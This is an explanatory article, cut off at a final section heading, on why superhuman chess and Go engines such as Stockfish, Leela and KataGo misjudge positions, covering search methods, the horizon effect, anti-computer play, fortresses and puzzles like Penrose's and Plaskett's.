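# Inconsistencies and Blind Spots in Superhuman Chess and Go Engines

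## How chess and Go engines judge a position

A chess or Go engine is a program that evaluates positions and chooses moves. Engines have outplayed the best humans at chess since the late 1990s, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, and at Go since 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one. Yet superhuman engines sometimes give contradictory scores to positions that are effectively the same, or lose to an opponent that an ordinary amateur could beat.

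These errors have several causes, most of which stem from how an engine produces its evaluation, the score it gives a position. To produce this score, a neural network makes an immediate estimate from the board alone, and a search looks ahead through possible moves and replies, applying the network to the positions it reaches.

### The rules that matter

In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it and removes its stones from the board. An eye is an empty space that one group surrounds. A group with two separate eyes cannot be captured, because an attacker would have to fill both, and the first stone played in either eye would have no liberties.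 A group that cannot make two eyes, and cannot escape by capturing enemy stones, is dead even while its stones remain on the board.

A Go player may pass instead of moving, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each side then counts its stones plus the empty points that only its stones border. White also gets a fixed bonus for moving second, which normally includes a half point to prevent draws. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The Tromp-Taylor rules, written for computers, skip this step and count every stone on the board as alive. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked the Go engine KataGo under these rules, and one of their attacks depended on dead stones not being removed.

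A chess position includes more than the placement of the pieces. Castling, the joint move of king and rook, is legal only if neither piece has moved before, so two identical diagrams can differ in castling rights. A player may also claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so a winning position may be a draw in practice if 49 such moves have already been made. When a player has only one legal move, typically because they are in check, playing it cannot change who is winning, since there was no alternative.

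### Alpha-beta search in Stockfish

Stockfish, the leading open-source chess engine, uses alpha-beta search. Suppose White has two candidate moves. The engine examines the first to a depth of some number of plies (single moves by one side) and finds that White comes out at least 30 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) ahead whatever Black does. It then finds that Black's first reply to the second move leaves White 50 centipawns behind. Because Black can choose that reply, the second move is worth at most −50 to White, so the engine drops it without examining Black's other replies.

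With 35 legal moves in each position, a full search to ten plies would examine about 2.8 quadrillion final positions. Alpha-beta with ideal move ordering examines roughly 100 million and returns the same answer. Stockfish's variant, principal variation search, saves a little more work by assuming that the first move it tries is the best. For each remaining move, it checks only whether the move beats the first one, which takes less computation than finding the move's value. If the move does beat the first one, Stockfish searches it again in full.

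Those cuts are logically safe, but Stockfish also makes others that are not. It searches moves that look unpromising less deeply and skips some altogether. This lets it search far ahead in the lines it does follow, but it can also make it miss a quiet winning move.

Stockfish scores the position at the end of each line it searches. Since 2020 it has done this with an "efficiently updatable neural network", or NNUE, whose input is roughly a list of which piece stands on which square. A move changes only a few entries in the list, so the program updates the first layer's sums with a few additions and subtractions instead of recomputing them, and the later layers are tiny. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 searches more than 500 million positions a second. Stockfish initially used the network alongside an evaluation function written by human experts, which it removed in version 16.1.

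### Tree search with policy and value networks

Leela Chess Zero and KataGo are based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. Unlike engines that search many positions with a small network, they use a much larger network and search far fewer positions. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) ran Leela at 400 positions per evaluation and still considered it superhuman.

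The network has two outputs. The policy network, or policy head, gives every legal move a probability, which is roughly a guess at how much of a long search would be spent on that move. The value network, or value head, estimates who will win. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses both. Starting from the current position, it moves down the tree of moves already examined until it reaches a new position, runs the network there once, and carries the value back up the path, reversing the sign at each step because the players alternate. Each of these passes is called a visit. After its allotted number of visits, the engine normally plays the move that received the most.

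The choice at each step of the walk follows a rule with the name PUCT. In its standard form, the search takes the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through *a*, and P(a) is the move's policy probability. N is the number of visits so far to the current position, n(a) is the number of those that went through *a*, and c is a constant that sets the weight of exploration. The search favors moves that have led to good positions so far (a high Q) and moves that have a high policy probability but few visits.

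When P(a) is tiny, the search can overlook a move for a long time. Suppose c = 1.5, the favourite move has probability 0.6 and a steady average value of 0.2, and unvisited moves start with a value of 0. (Real engines set that starting value more carefully and let c vary, but the arithmetic takes the same form.) If the favourite has taken all the visits so far, a rival with probability 0.1 gets its first visit after about 10. A rival with probability 0.001 gets its first visit after about 19,000, so a search of 400 visits never examines it. If that first visit returns a value of 0, perhaps because the point of the move only appears five plies later, the second comes after some 73,000 visits. The search therefore shares the policy network's blind spots, at least until it is very large. Alpha-beta search doesn't have this particular failure, though its own reductions can have a similar effect.

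### Self-play

KataGo's network learns from games the engine plays against itself. According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo picks each move by tree search, then trains the policy head to imitate the search result and the value head to predict who won the game. The search is better than the raw policy, so imitating it improves the policy, which in turn improves the next search. By late 2026, volunteers' computers had generated more than 106 million training games for KataGo's public training run, which began in November 2020.

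Self-play should expose and remove easily found exploits, but in practice it does not guarantee that an engine has no weaknesses. Idealised versions provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training can cycle between strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. It also gives the network direct feedback only on the kinds of position that its own games reach. Even over millions of games, the network gets no such feedback on patterns that neither side has reason to build.

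Stockfish's developers trained its version 18 networks on more than 100 billion positions with evaluations from Leela. For version 19, they rescored hundreds of billions of training positions with a strong Leela network. The two engines search in very different ways, but their evaluations are not independent, because a mistake in Leela's values could pass into Stockfish's network.

### Centipawns, expected results and win probabilities

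Leela reports an expected result *q* between −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and 1 (a certain win), with 0 for a draw. To get a win probability from it one also needs the probability of a draw, *d*. Write *w* and *l* for the probabilities of winning and losing. Then q = w − l and w + l = 1 − d, and adding the two equations gives

p(win) = w = (q + 1 − d)/2

A score of *q* = 0.2 can describe very different positions. If the draw probability *d* is 0.7, the player wins 25% of the time and loses 5%. If *d* is 0.1, the player wins 55% and loses 35%. In Go, *d* is zero, so *p*(win) is (*q* + 1)/2. For a fixed *d*, a difference of 0.4 in *q* means a difference of 20 percentage points in winning chances, which is easy to forget when comparing results in different units.

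There is no universal formula for converting centipawns to *q*. Stockfish now scales its output so that a score of 100 centipawns means the engine wins about half its games against itself and draws most of the rest, which corresponds to a *q* of about 0.5. Above that, *q* soon levels off, so a gain from 900 to 1,200 centipawns hardly matters, while a gain from 0 to 100 may decide the game. Fluri and colleagues converted Stockfish's scores to the range from −1 to 1 but still warned against comparing a gap in Stockfish's scores directly with one in Leela's.

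### How strong the engines are in late 2026

Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated D points above an opponent is expected to score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game. Stockfish 19 came out on 5 September 2026, according to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026). Its developers measured a gain of up to 44 Elo over version 18, which would give it about 56% of the points in a match between the two. According to the Stockfish project, version 18 was already stronger than any human, even on old or low-end hardware.

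Leela is close behind Stockfish, by a margin that depends on the graphics card Leela runs on. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rated Stockfish 18 at 4093 and Leela at 4080 in Fischer Random, a form of chess with shuffled starting positions. Leela's margin of error was 21 points, so the list does not show which of the two is stronger. A newer engine, Reckless, was rated above both at 4101. Reckless also reached the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship that ended in April 2026, where Stockfish beat it 59–41, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Leela had been the runner-up in the previous six seasons. These ratings cannot be compared with human ratings, because the engines play only one another.

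KataGo's ratings may also be mildly inflated, according to its project page, because its networks play only other KataGo networks. The project began moving its self-play to a stronger design, the transformer, in August 2026. For Go, though, a recent match allows a comparison with a human. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap because, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), humans can no longer compete with top Go programs on even terms. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) valued the two stones at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop computing during Shin's turns. According to 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026), Shin lost the first game badly and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points. Three games are a small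 sample, but they suggest a gap of very roughly two stones under those conditions.

### Superhuman play, perfect play and inconsistency

The engines can beat the best humans, but they don't play perfectly, which would mean never making a move that worsens the result. Under perfect play every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, and an engine gives a score such as 0.37 because it has not worked out which. Go has around 10^172 possible states, so nobody can compute the result of perfect play, and Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo must have weak spots. They distinguish strength from exploitability, which is how much better the best possible counter-strategy does against an engine than it could against perfect play. A rating measures results only against the opponents an engine happens to meet, so it puts no limit on exploitability.

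It is hard to show that a superhuman engine is wrong about a particular position, because no human is a reliable judge. Tablebases hold the exact results for chess positions with only a few pieces. For other positions, one can look for an inconsistency, meaning two evaluations that cannot both be right under the rules of the game. In the general form given by Fluri and colleagues, a human can verify that a relation P holds between positions, and P implies that a relation Q holds between their true values. If the engine's scores violate Q, at least one of them is wrong.

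In the simplest case, two equivalent positions must have equal values. Rotating a chessboard, for example, gives an equivalent position if there are no pawns and no castling rights. The values before and after a forced move must also agree, once the sign of the second value is reversed because the other player is now to move.

The size of the disagreement limits how right the engine can be. Let the engine's two scores be *a* and *b*, a distance *g* apart, and let *v* be the true value that the positions share. The two errors must together cover the distance between the scores:

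|a − v| + |b − v| ≥ |a − b| = g

The two errors add up to at least *g*, so at least one score is wrong by *g*/2 or more. For example, if the scores are 0.6 and −0.2, at least one is off by 0.4 or more. If *v* is the result under perfect play, it can only be −1, 0 or 1, and the larger error is then at least 0.6. The argument doesn't show which score is wrong, and both may be.

An evaluation is a forecast made with limited computation, so a single score of 0.4 in a drawn position is not a blunder. The bound still applies to a pair of scores for a position and its rotation, because it requires only that the two positions have the same value. They do, whether *v* means the result of perfect play or the average result between strong players who are indifferent to how the board is turned. If the score instead forecasts how this particular engine will do, the two scores can differ and both be right,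 but only because the engine plays worse on one of the boards, which is itself a fault. The method's main weakness is that an engine passes the test if it misjudges a position in the same way from every angle.

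## The horizon effect and anti-computer play in chess

Every search has to stop somewhere, and the score at the stopping point can be badly wrong if something important is about to happen. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion who had turned to computer science, called this the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). The best programs of that time searched about five plies.

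A program evaluates moves only by its scores for the positions at the last ply of its search. If it cannot avoid a loss but can delay it, some of the lines it searches will end just before the loss happens, and those lines get the best scores. So the program plays the delaying moves, even when they give up material and the loss still happens.

### A trapped bishop, ply by ply

The standard example comes from Berliner's *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974). A black pawn on b5 attacks White's bishop on a4. The bishop can retreat to b3, but Black then traps it by pushing another pawn from c5 to c4. White's best option is to take that pawn with the bishop and let Black recapture. If a pawn counts as 1 point and a bishop as 3, White ends up 2 points worse off.

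White can also push a pawn to e5, where it attacks a knight. Suppose the program searches three plies and then plays out any captures before scoring. It compares these two lines:

- White retreats the bishop to b3, Black pushes to c4, and White takes the pawn. Playing out the captures adds Black's recapture, so the score is −2.
- White pushes to e5, Black takes that pawn, and White retreats the bishop to b3. The three plies are used up and Black has no good capture, so the score is −1.

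The program therefore pushes the pawn. A search two plies deeper would show that, in the second line, Black pushes to c4 and wins the bishop for a pawn, which brings the score to −3.

| White's first move | Score at 3 plies | Score at 5 plies |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop to b3 | −2 | −2 |
| Pawn to e5 | −1 | −3 |

If the program searched five plies deep, it would accept the loss of the bishop immediately. With a three-ply search, it has already lost a pawn by its next turn, when it looks for another way to delay losing the bishop, such as giving up a rook for a bishop. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

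The extra two plies help here only because White runs out of delaying moves that lose little material. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, gives an example, based on a study by Hermann Kaindl, in which a white bishop attacks the black queen along a diagonal. Black can block the diagonal with four pawns, one after another, and the bishop takes each of them. Each block and capture takes two plies, so even an eight-ply search may score the queen as safe and count only the four pawns as lost.

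### Taking a gain too early

A chess program that searches to a limited depth may play delaying moves that push an unavoidable loss beyond that depth, where the search no longer detects it. Berliner called this the negative horizon effect. In the positive form, the program takes a gain that would have been bigger or safer later, or one that isn't real.

In one of Berliner's positions, White has a pawn two steps from promotion. A three-ply search finds that if White pushes it now, Black has to give up a knight to stop it, which looks like a good trade. If White first made two quiet bishop moves, Black could not stop the pawn. But the pawn would then promote after the third ply, so the program takes the knight and is left with the difficult task of mating with a bishop and a knight.

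In another position, White wants to put a knight on a strong central square, but a black pawn can immediately drive it away. A five-ply search chooses to trade pawns and rooks first. The trades take up four plies and the knight move takes the fifth, so Black's pawn move falls just outside the search. White has already made the first pawn trade by the time it discovers the problem. Berliner blamed this second case on the search, but the first mostly on missing chess knowledge.

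### Quiescence search and extensions

The usual first remedy is quiescence search, which continues past the last ply until the position is quiet enough to score. It typically considers only captures and replies to check, and the side to move may also decline to capture and accept the current score. This prevents the crudest error, in which a search stops right after a queen takes a defended pawn and scores the position as a pawn gained. Stockfish still uses quiescence search, and a comment in its source code, quoted in *Quiescent Search* (2026), gives the horizon effect as the reason.

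The program in the bishop example went wrong despite having a quiescence search, because the move that traps the bishop is not a capture. Marsland notes that the method also handles forks and threats of mate badly. One could add quiet threats to the moves it examines, but there are so many that the extra search would soon need a depth limit too, which would give it a horizon of its own. In osvitashev's thread *Quiescence Search and hanging pieces*, Jonathan Rosenthal advises against treating quiescence search as a perfect solver of tactics. Its purpose is to keep the search from ending in the middle of a series of captures.

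The other remedy is to search some lines deeper than the rest. In the 1960s, Richard Greenblatt's program followed any new best line for another two plies to see whether it still looked good. This exposes the push to c4 in the bishop example but misses threats that take two or more moves to carry out. Such threats were rare in the games of the time, so Berliner thought programmers hadn't noticed the problem yet.

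Later engines searched deeper on lines with checks, and then on lines with a "singular" move, one much better than every alternative. Stockfish has used a restricted form of this since 2009, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Singular Extensions*. It sets aside the move that looked best in an earlier search and searches the others to about half the usual depth. If they all score much worse, it searches the best move deeper. The code allows this only while a line is shorter than twice the nominal depth, since otherwise the search could get stuck. Each line therefore still has a last ply, but its depth now varies from line to line.

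Programmers have disagreed about how much the horizon effect matters. Chess Programming Wiki's *Horizon Effect* reproduces a 1998 exchange in which Amir Ban objected to the view that programmers could do little about it except make the program faster. Ban thought that horizon errors usually limited a program's strength more than its search depth did, and that searching every line more deeply was a poor way to reduce them. Neither side expected to eliminate the effect.

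Berliner wanted to drop the fixed search depth. His program, CAPS-II, applied the same rules throughout the search and stopped when it ran out of relevant forcing moves. It solved some deep tactical problems but did not play complete games well. Berliner also wrongly took the lack of progress between 1968 and 1973 as a sign that the standard design was near its limit. By 1980 the program Belle, which used special hardware, had won the world computer championship. Marsland considered this perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of chess knowledge.

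### Playing beyond the horizon

Human players soon learned to cause these errors on purpose. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), a translation of a 1983 article, describes a lost position in which White can take a knight in the corner. If White takes it, the computer has nothing left to save and wins with its pawns. Friedel moved the king away instead. The CC Sensory 9 chess computer, playing at a low level, then gave up two pawns to "save" the knight, and the game was a draw.

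More computing time fixes many errors of this kind. In a rapid game in Copenhagen in 1993, Deep Blue lost to Svend Hamann after having an advantage. JBNielsen writes in *24 February 1993* that later analysis showed a few more seconds of computing would have prevented the bad moves.

Slow plans are much harder to catch by searching longer. Müller and Schaeffer (2018), in *Man Versus Machine*, list the weaknesses that strong players found in the computers of the early 1990s. Several involve positions in which nothing happens for a long time. In a closed position, where locked pawns keep the pieces apart, a player may need twenty moves to bring the pieces to the right squares before opening the game. A piece may also be trapped for good behind a wall of pawns while the program still counts it at full value. The international master David Levy summed up the anti-computer approach as "do nothing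 but do it very well". The player waited for the computer, which had no plan either, to weaken its own position.

Anti-computer play worked well enough at first. In the 1988 Aegon tournament in The Hague, 16 humans beat 16 computers 53–43. Some of the humans were local players who prided themselves on beating computers this way.

### Kasparov against X3D Fritz, 2003

The best-known example is the third game of Garry Kasparov's match against X3D Fritz in New York, on 16 November 2003. The two were about equally strong. Mueller (2003), in *Kasparov,G (2830)*, gives Kasparov's rating as 2830 and Fritz's as 2807, and the match ended 2–2. The game was slow chess and lasted more than four hours, according to Dawn's *Kasparov outwits computer* (2003). Fritz ran on four processors and usually searched 12 to 20 plies, according to the match website's analysis, quoted in *Human v machine* (2003).

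Kasparov locked the position with a chain of pawns that reached b6 on move 12, and won a pawn on move 16. Mueller found it very surprising that Fritz still did not rate its position as much worse. Fritz's only active plan as Black was to push the f-pawn towards White's king. On move 18 Kasparov put a rook on b2, where it guarded f2, although nothing was attacking that square yet. According to the website, Fritz would start such an attack only if its search found a line in which the attack succeeded, and the rook made that less likely. Fritz shuffled its pieces and never moved the f-pawn.

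Fritz's team resigned on move 45. According to ChessBase, Fritz then evaluated the position as only about a pawn and a half in White's favour, and it showed no sign of finding a plan. The winning line that ChessBase gives from the final position runs for 16 plies before White's extra pawn starts to move. That pawn needs two more moves to become a queen, so the queen appears at ply 20 at the earliest, which is at the far end of Fritz's usual search range.

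But search depth may not be the whole explanation. Mueller wondered whether the programmers had stopped Fritz from making pawn moves that weaken its own king. If so, the fault was partly in the evaluation, and a few extra plies might not have helped. Black's position was not hopeless from the start. The Washington Times (2003) compared it with a very similar one from 1948, in which Paul Keres beat Samuel Reshevsky with Black.

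### Nakamura against Rybka, 2008

In 2003, it was no great upset when the world's top-rated player beat a program of similar strength. But Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, the top engine of 2008, in an Internet Chess Club game with three minutes per player and no added time per move. Copeland describes the game in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*.

Nakamura let Rybka gain space until the pawns were completely blocked, then twice gave up a rook for a less valuable piece. Rybka was ahead on material but could not break through, and the fifty-move rule was about to end the game in a draw. It avoided the draw with a pawn break, which was a serious mistake. This looks like another horizon error. Once the draw came within reach of the search, every waiting move would have scored zero, while the pawn break preserved Rybka's material lead and delayed the consequences. Nakamura then broke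 through and checkmated it on move 271.

Three minutes for 271 moves is less than 0.7 seconds per move, and Copeland notes that Rybka was in severe time trouble when it went wrong again later. Other players were trying this too. Copeland remembers watching masters work out by trial and error how to draw against the engine, which repeated the same strategic mistakes from game to game. *More on computers and humans* (2008) relays a similar account of Nakamura drawing very fast games against a computer rated 3600 on the site, 300 points above him. At that gap, the Elo formula gives the weaker player about 15% of the points, so each draw was a good result. The win over Rybka shows that the method could beat a stronger engine at blitz, but it is little evidence of how often it did or whether it would have worked in a slow game.

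### Why the strategy stopped working

Vladimir Kramnik, the former world champion who wrote the foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book, believes that by around 2010 humans no longer had a chance against chess engines. He had drawn a match with Deep Fritz in 2002 and lost one in 2006.

Faster computers and more selective search must have caused much of that change. Neural evaluation cannot explain it, because Stockfish got its network only in 2020. Neural networks helped later, because an engine that learns its evaluations from game results can give a high score to a slow build-up that usually wins, even when the win is fifty plies away and beyond the reach of its search.

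*Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) reports that Nakamura, then the world number two, lost a series of online blitz games 14–2 in 2025 to LeelaKnightOdds, a version of Leela tuned to start without one of its knights. The old advice to keep the position closed may even be the opposite of what works against this bot. When it plays without its queen's knight, it does well in closed openings, and people have found better chances in sharp, well-studied lines. Part of the reason may be the handicap, since a player who is a piece ahead usually wants open lines and exchanges.

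The horizon errors of the 1980s are mostly gone. Friedel shows a position in which programs of that era could throw away a win by giving up four pawns trying to save a doomed rook. By 2020, engines needed only a second or two to find a forced mate in 14 in the same position. Engines still have a different problem with blocked positions, especially fortresses, where they can report a large advantage even though the opponent can draw just by keeping the position closed.

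## Fortresses and puzzles that mislead chess engines

In a fortress, the side with less material holds a draw because the stronger side cannot break through. Locked pawns often keep the attacking pieces out, and the defender only has to move a piece back and forth.

Engines misjudge fortresses because the score at the end of each line depends heavily on material, which stays the same however the two sides shuffle. Every line therefore ends with about the same high score, and the search returns that score. In a horizon error, the engine misses an event just past the last ply it searches, such as the loss of a bishop, but a fortress has no such event at any depth. A 30-ply search that ends with one side a queen ahead gives about the same score whether that side can win in another ten plies or can't win at all.

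An engine can even fail to win a won position when its score stays constant. Guid and Bratko (2012), in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, had Rybka 2.1c, a 2006 engine, play king and rook against king, one of the simplest wins in chess. At depths of four plies or more, it gave every winning position the same score, 4.92 pawns, so the scores did not favour moves that brought mate closer. In 100 games against perfect defence, a ten-ply search failed to win 19 times. A two-ply search, whose scores still varied, won every game. Later versions of Rybka did not have the problem.

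### Penrose's puzzle

In March 2017, an institute newly founded by the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose published a position meant to be easy for people and impossible for computers. White, to move, has a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6. (Letters count the columns from White's left, and numbers count the rows from White's side.) Black has:

- a king on a6, a queen on a5, and rooks on a4 and b5
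- bishops on e5, f4 and g3
- pawns on a3, a7, b4, b6 and c5

With a queen worth 9, a rook 5 and a bishop 3, Black is 29 points ahead. But Black can move only its bishops. Its king, queen, rooks and pawns are jammed together on the left of the board and have no legal moves. The only empty square next to Black's king is b7, which the white pawn on c6 guards.

All three bishops move on dark squares, so they can never capture White's pawns, which stand on light squares. If White's king also stays on light squares, the bishops can never check it, and it always has a square to move to. White draws by moving the king, without capturing the rooks or advancing the c6 pawn.

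Friedel tried the position on an old engine for ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017), and Fritz 13 put Black 31.72 pawns ahead. Houdini 5, searching 34 plies, gave Black 24.91. Stockfish 8 still had Black 28 pawns ahead after five minutes, according to Doggers, in *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?*

The three bishops create very few positions, although the institute blamed them for engines' difficulty, saying they create more positions than all the computers on Earth could search. The bishops have 26 free dark squares, which allows 2,600 arrangements, and White's king has at most 25 light squares, so the defence involves at most 65,000 placements of the pieces. In *Penrose Puzzle*, the programmer H. G. Muller estimated that a computer could build a tablebase for three bishops against a king in about a tenth of a second. Ordinary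 engines lack a step that checks whether the blocked pieces can ever move.

Extra bishops make the draw harder to find by search alone. Removing one was not enough, but when Friedel removed two, Fritz 13 found the draw within seconds, probably because a single bishop soon runs out of new positions and the lines start to repeat.

### When the fifty-move rule takes effect

Black cannot capture anything or move a pawn, so the fifty-move rule guarantees White the draw. The rule requires fifty moves by each side, or 100 plies, so an engine that searches 34 plies reaches the limit only after 66 plies of shuffling (33 moves by each player). Until then, its score stays high. After that, every line ends in a draw and the score drops to zero, although the position has not meaningfully changed.

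Stockfish shrinks its score as n, the number of plies since the last capture or pawn move, rises. A line of its code, quoted in *Why don't engines consider the 50-move rule?* (2025), subtracts n/212 of the score. At n = 99, one ply before the draw, this would still leave about 15 of the 28 pawns.

Engines store the scores of positions they have already searched. Stockfish leaves the fifty-move count out of these records because including it weakens play, so a score stored early in the count can be badly wrong near the end. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20200109-1848* (2020) describes a tournament game that Stockfish spoiled this way, after which its developers stopped it from using stored scores when the count is close to 100.

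### A wrong score with the right moves

Despite these scores, strong engines easily draw Penrose's position as White, as Penrose acknowledged in a quote in Futility Closet's *Black and White 256* (2020). Some programs set to a low level went wrong as Black. They avoided a draw by repetition even when this meant losing their bishops one by one, and eventually let White's c-pawn become a queen.

A near-copy of the puzzle shows how an engine can misjudge the position and still play it well. The version Desevac posted in *The computer unsolvable position* adds a white knight on c3, which has to move to safety. An engine put White about 15 or 16 pawns behind after each of the four moves that draw, and found a forced mate for Black after each of the other eight. It scored the drawing moves far too low but still ranked them above the losing ones.

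The engine's evaluation is wrong even as a forecast of its own games, because the engine would draw this position against itself every time. The error is arguably harmless if the moves are right.

Penrose suspects that the human mind uses quantum effects to do things that no ordinary computer can. His puzzle is poor evidence for this, since an ordinary program can solve it. In 2021, Crystal, a version of Stockfish with added code for detecting fortresses, scored the knight version as a draw in 0.2 seconds on one core of an old processor.

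According to its release notes, version 18 of standard Stockfish also evaluates fortresses "significantly better" than earlier versions, partly because of a technique called correction history. The technique adjusts the immediate evaluation of a position using patterns the engine has found during the search. The notes give no test results for fortresses and no score for Penrose's position.

### Detecting a fortress from level scores

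Guid and Bratko used this symptom as a test for fortresses. In a won position, an engine's score normally rises as it searches deeper and finds more of the win. If the score stays level from some depth onwards, and several moves have nearly the same score, the position may be a fortress.

Their main example comes from a 1970 game between Arshak Petrosian and László Hazai. Hazai, playing Black, was losing and offered his queen for a knight. Petrosian took it, as did all the leading programs of 2012. Black could then seal the last open route with two pawn moves, leaving White with a queen against a bishop but no way to break through. Rybka's score for the sealed position stayed between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns at every depth from 2 to 20 plies. White should have declined the queen and gone after the pawn on a5 with the king and knight, a slow but winning plan.

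Guid and Bratko then ran Rybka and Houdini on twelve fortresses from an endgame manual by Mark Dvoretsky. In all twelve, both engines' scores levelled off by 20 plies, apart from small oscillations in Houdini's. They didn't test a matching set of won positions, so the experiment doesn't show how often the method would mistake a won position for a fortress.

Dvoretsky's rook ending had a level score but was a simple win. In another of his positions, the scores of the leading moves stay level up to a search depth of 20 plies, but White can break through by sacrificing two of the last three pawns. With its normal settings, Rybka did not recommend the sacrifice even at 30 plies.

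For such cases, Guid and Bratko suggest making the engine compute an exact score for every legal move, which alpha-beta search normally avoids. The pawn sacrifice at first scored worse than other moves, but its score kept rising with depth, and at 17 plies it became the first choice. Scoring every move to 12 plies still took under ten seconds on their computer. They thought the method would suit correspondence players, who have days for each move.

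### A team of AlphaZero players

Neural engines learn from game results, so they might recognise fortresses better. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues at DeepMind tested this with AlphaZero in *Diversifying AI* (2023). Their "Penrose set" has 53 positions, including Penrose's puzzle, variations on it, and other fortresses and blocked positions. The engine has to predict each position's result on a scale where a loss is 0, a draw 0.5 and a win 1, and a position counts as solved if the prediction is within 0.25 of the true result.

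After a shortened training run, AlphaZero solved only 3.6% of the set with a million simulations per position. Lack of training explains part of this result, because a fully trained version solved 40.9% with the same amount of search. In Penrose's original puzzle, the value network of the version with less training predicted a win for White, while its search predicted a loss.

The researchers then started half of the shortened run's self-play games from the puzzle positions, without giving the engine the solutions, and it solved 96.2% of those same positions. When they trained it on 36 positions and tested it on 17 others chosen at random, it solved 15 of the 17. But when the 17 held-out positions were Penrose's original puzzle and its variations, it solved only two. Apparently the network had learned particular kinds of blocked position and not the general idea that neither side can make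 progress.

Their main experiment tested whether a varied team would do better. They trained one network to play as ten different players, with an extra input that selected the player. Player 0 was rewarded only for results. The other nine also earned a reward for placing their pieces differently, on average, from their most similar teammate. For each puzzle, all ten searched separately, and a rule based on their search values picked one answer.

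The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved after full training, with 100 million simulations per position. For "Any of the ten", a puzzle counts as solved if at least one player got it right. Stockfish 15 had 20 minutes per move.

| Puzzle set | AlphaZero | Player 0 | Team's pick | Any of the ten | Stockfish 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose (53 positions) | 45.3 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 | 56.6 |
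| Challenge (15) | 30.0 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 53.3 | 51.3 |
| Hard Talkchess (200) | 66.0 | 68.4 | 77.6 | 84.2 | 87.6 |
| Lichess (560) | 93.7 | 96.1 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 99.9 |

On the Penrose set, the ten players together solved about five more positions than AlphaZero, but the rule for choosing among them did no better than player 0 alone. The rule helped most on the Hard Talkchess set, a collection of puzzles that various engines had failed to solve over the years. Ten tries would help even if the players were all alike, so the researchers also compared the team with repeated searches by its best player on the Lichess puzzles, and the varied team solved more.

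Crystal's fortress code mostly helped it solve positions faster. With two minutes per move, Crystal solved 54.5% of the Penrose set, compared with 42.3% for Stockfish 15. With 20 minutes, Crystal solved only one more position than Stockfish.

### Plaskett's puzzle

Other composed positions mislead engines because the win starts with moves that look bad. Gijs van Breukelen composed the best-known example, which the English grandmaster James Plaskett showed to strong players at a Brussels tournament in 1987. Only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it. White starts with a knight check, and two moves later lets Black's king take the knight. In the corrected version, this forces mate in 15.

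Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, gave the puzzle to Stockfish 14 and Leela. In the original version, Stockfish scored the position at −2.84 for White after 77 seconds, at depth 30, and the winning move was not among its top five. After 18 minutes, at depth 39, it found the move and scored it at +3.99. The researchers attribute the delay to Stockfish searching unpromising moves less deeply, since the sacrifice leaves White further behind in material.

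Leela did not find the mate in the corrected version after 60 million nodes. Its policy network gave the winning first move a probability of 7.4%, compared with 15.8% for a knight capture, and the search spent 92.5% of its nodes on the capture and about 4.4 million on the winning move. When the researchers played the winning move for it, Leela found the mate after 5.5 million nodes, so the original search may have been close to succeeding. Stockfish needed about 500 million nodes from the same point. More search can solve a puzzle like this because it contains a mate to find, which a fortress does not.

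### Fortresses in real games

Friedel called Penrose's position "extremely contrived", and some positions in the Penrose set have more bishops than a normal game could produce. But such failures can't be dismissed as limited to compositions, because the Petrosian–Hazai position comes from a real game, as do at least five of the 15 Challenge puzzles.

Fortresses also arise when top engines play each other. The Spectator describes a game from April 2025 in which Leela, playing Black against Stockfish, gave up its queen on move 47 to build a fortress that Stockfish had misjudged. Stockfish shuffled its queen and rooks for more than thirty moves, then tried a rook sacrifice, but the game ended in a draw after 132 moves. Uski's *Nice TCEC position* shows an ending from the Top Chess Engine Championship in which Black holds a draw with three pawns against six. Stockfish 17 scored it at +2.72 for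 White after 53 seconds, while Leela gave +0.59 after 30 seconds.

These examples don't show how often fortresses decide games, but engine programmers have generally assumed that they do so too rarely to matter. In *Penrose Puzzle*, a programmer posting as Evert argues that engines usually defend a fortress correctly without recognising it, because most moves that break it lose quickly. Recognising a fortress would help only if the engine could do so early enough to steer towards or away from it, and Evert thinks this is too rare to justify the computing time.

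It would have helped in the Petrosian game. White's mistake came before the fortress existed, when the choice was between winning a queen and a slower plan that would have won the game. An engine that scores the fortress at nearly seven pawns will take the queen.

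## Contradictory scores for equivalent chess positions

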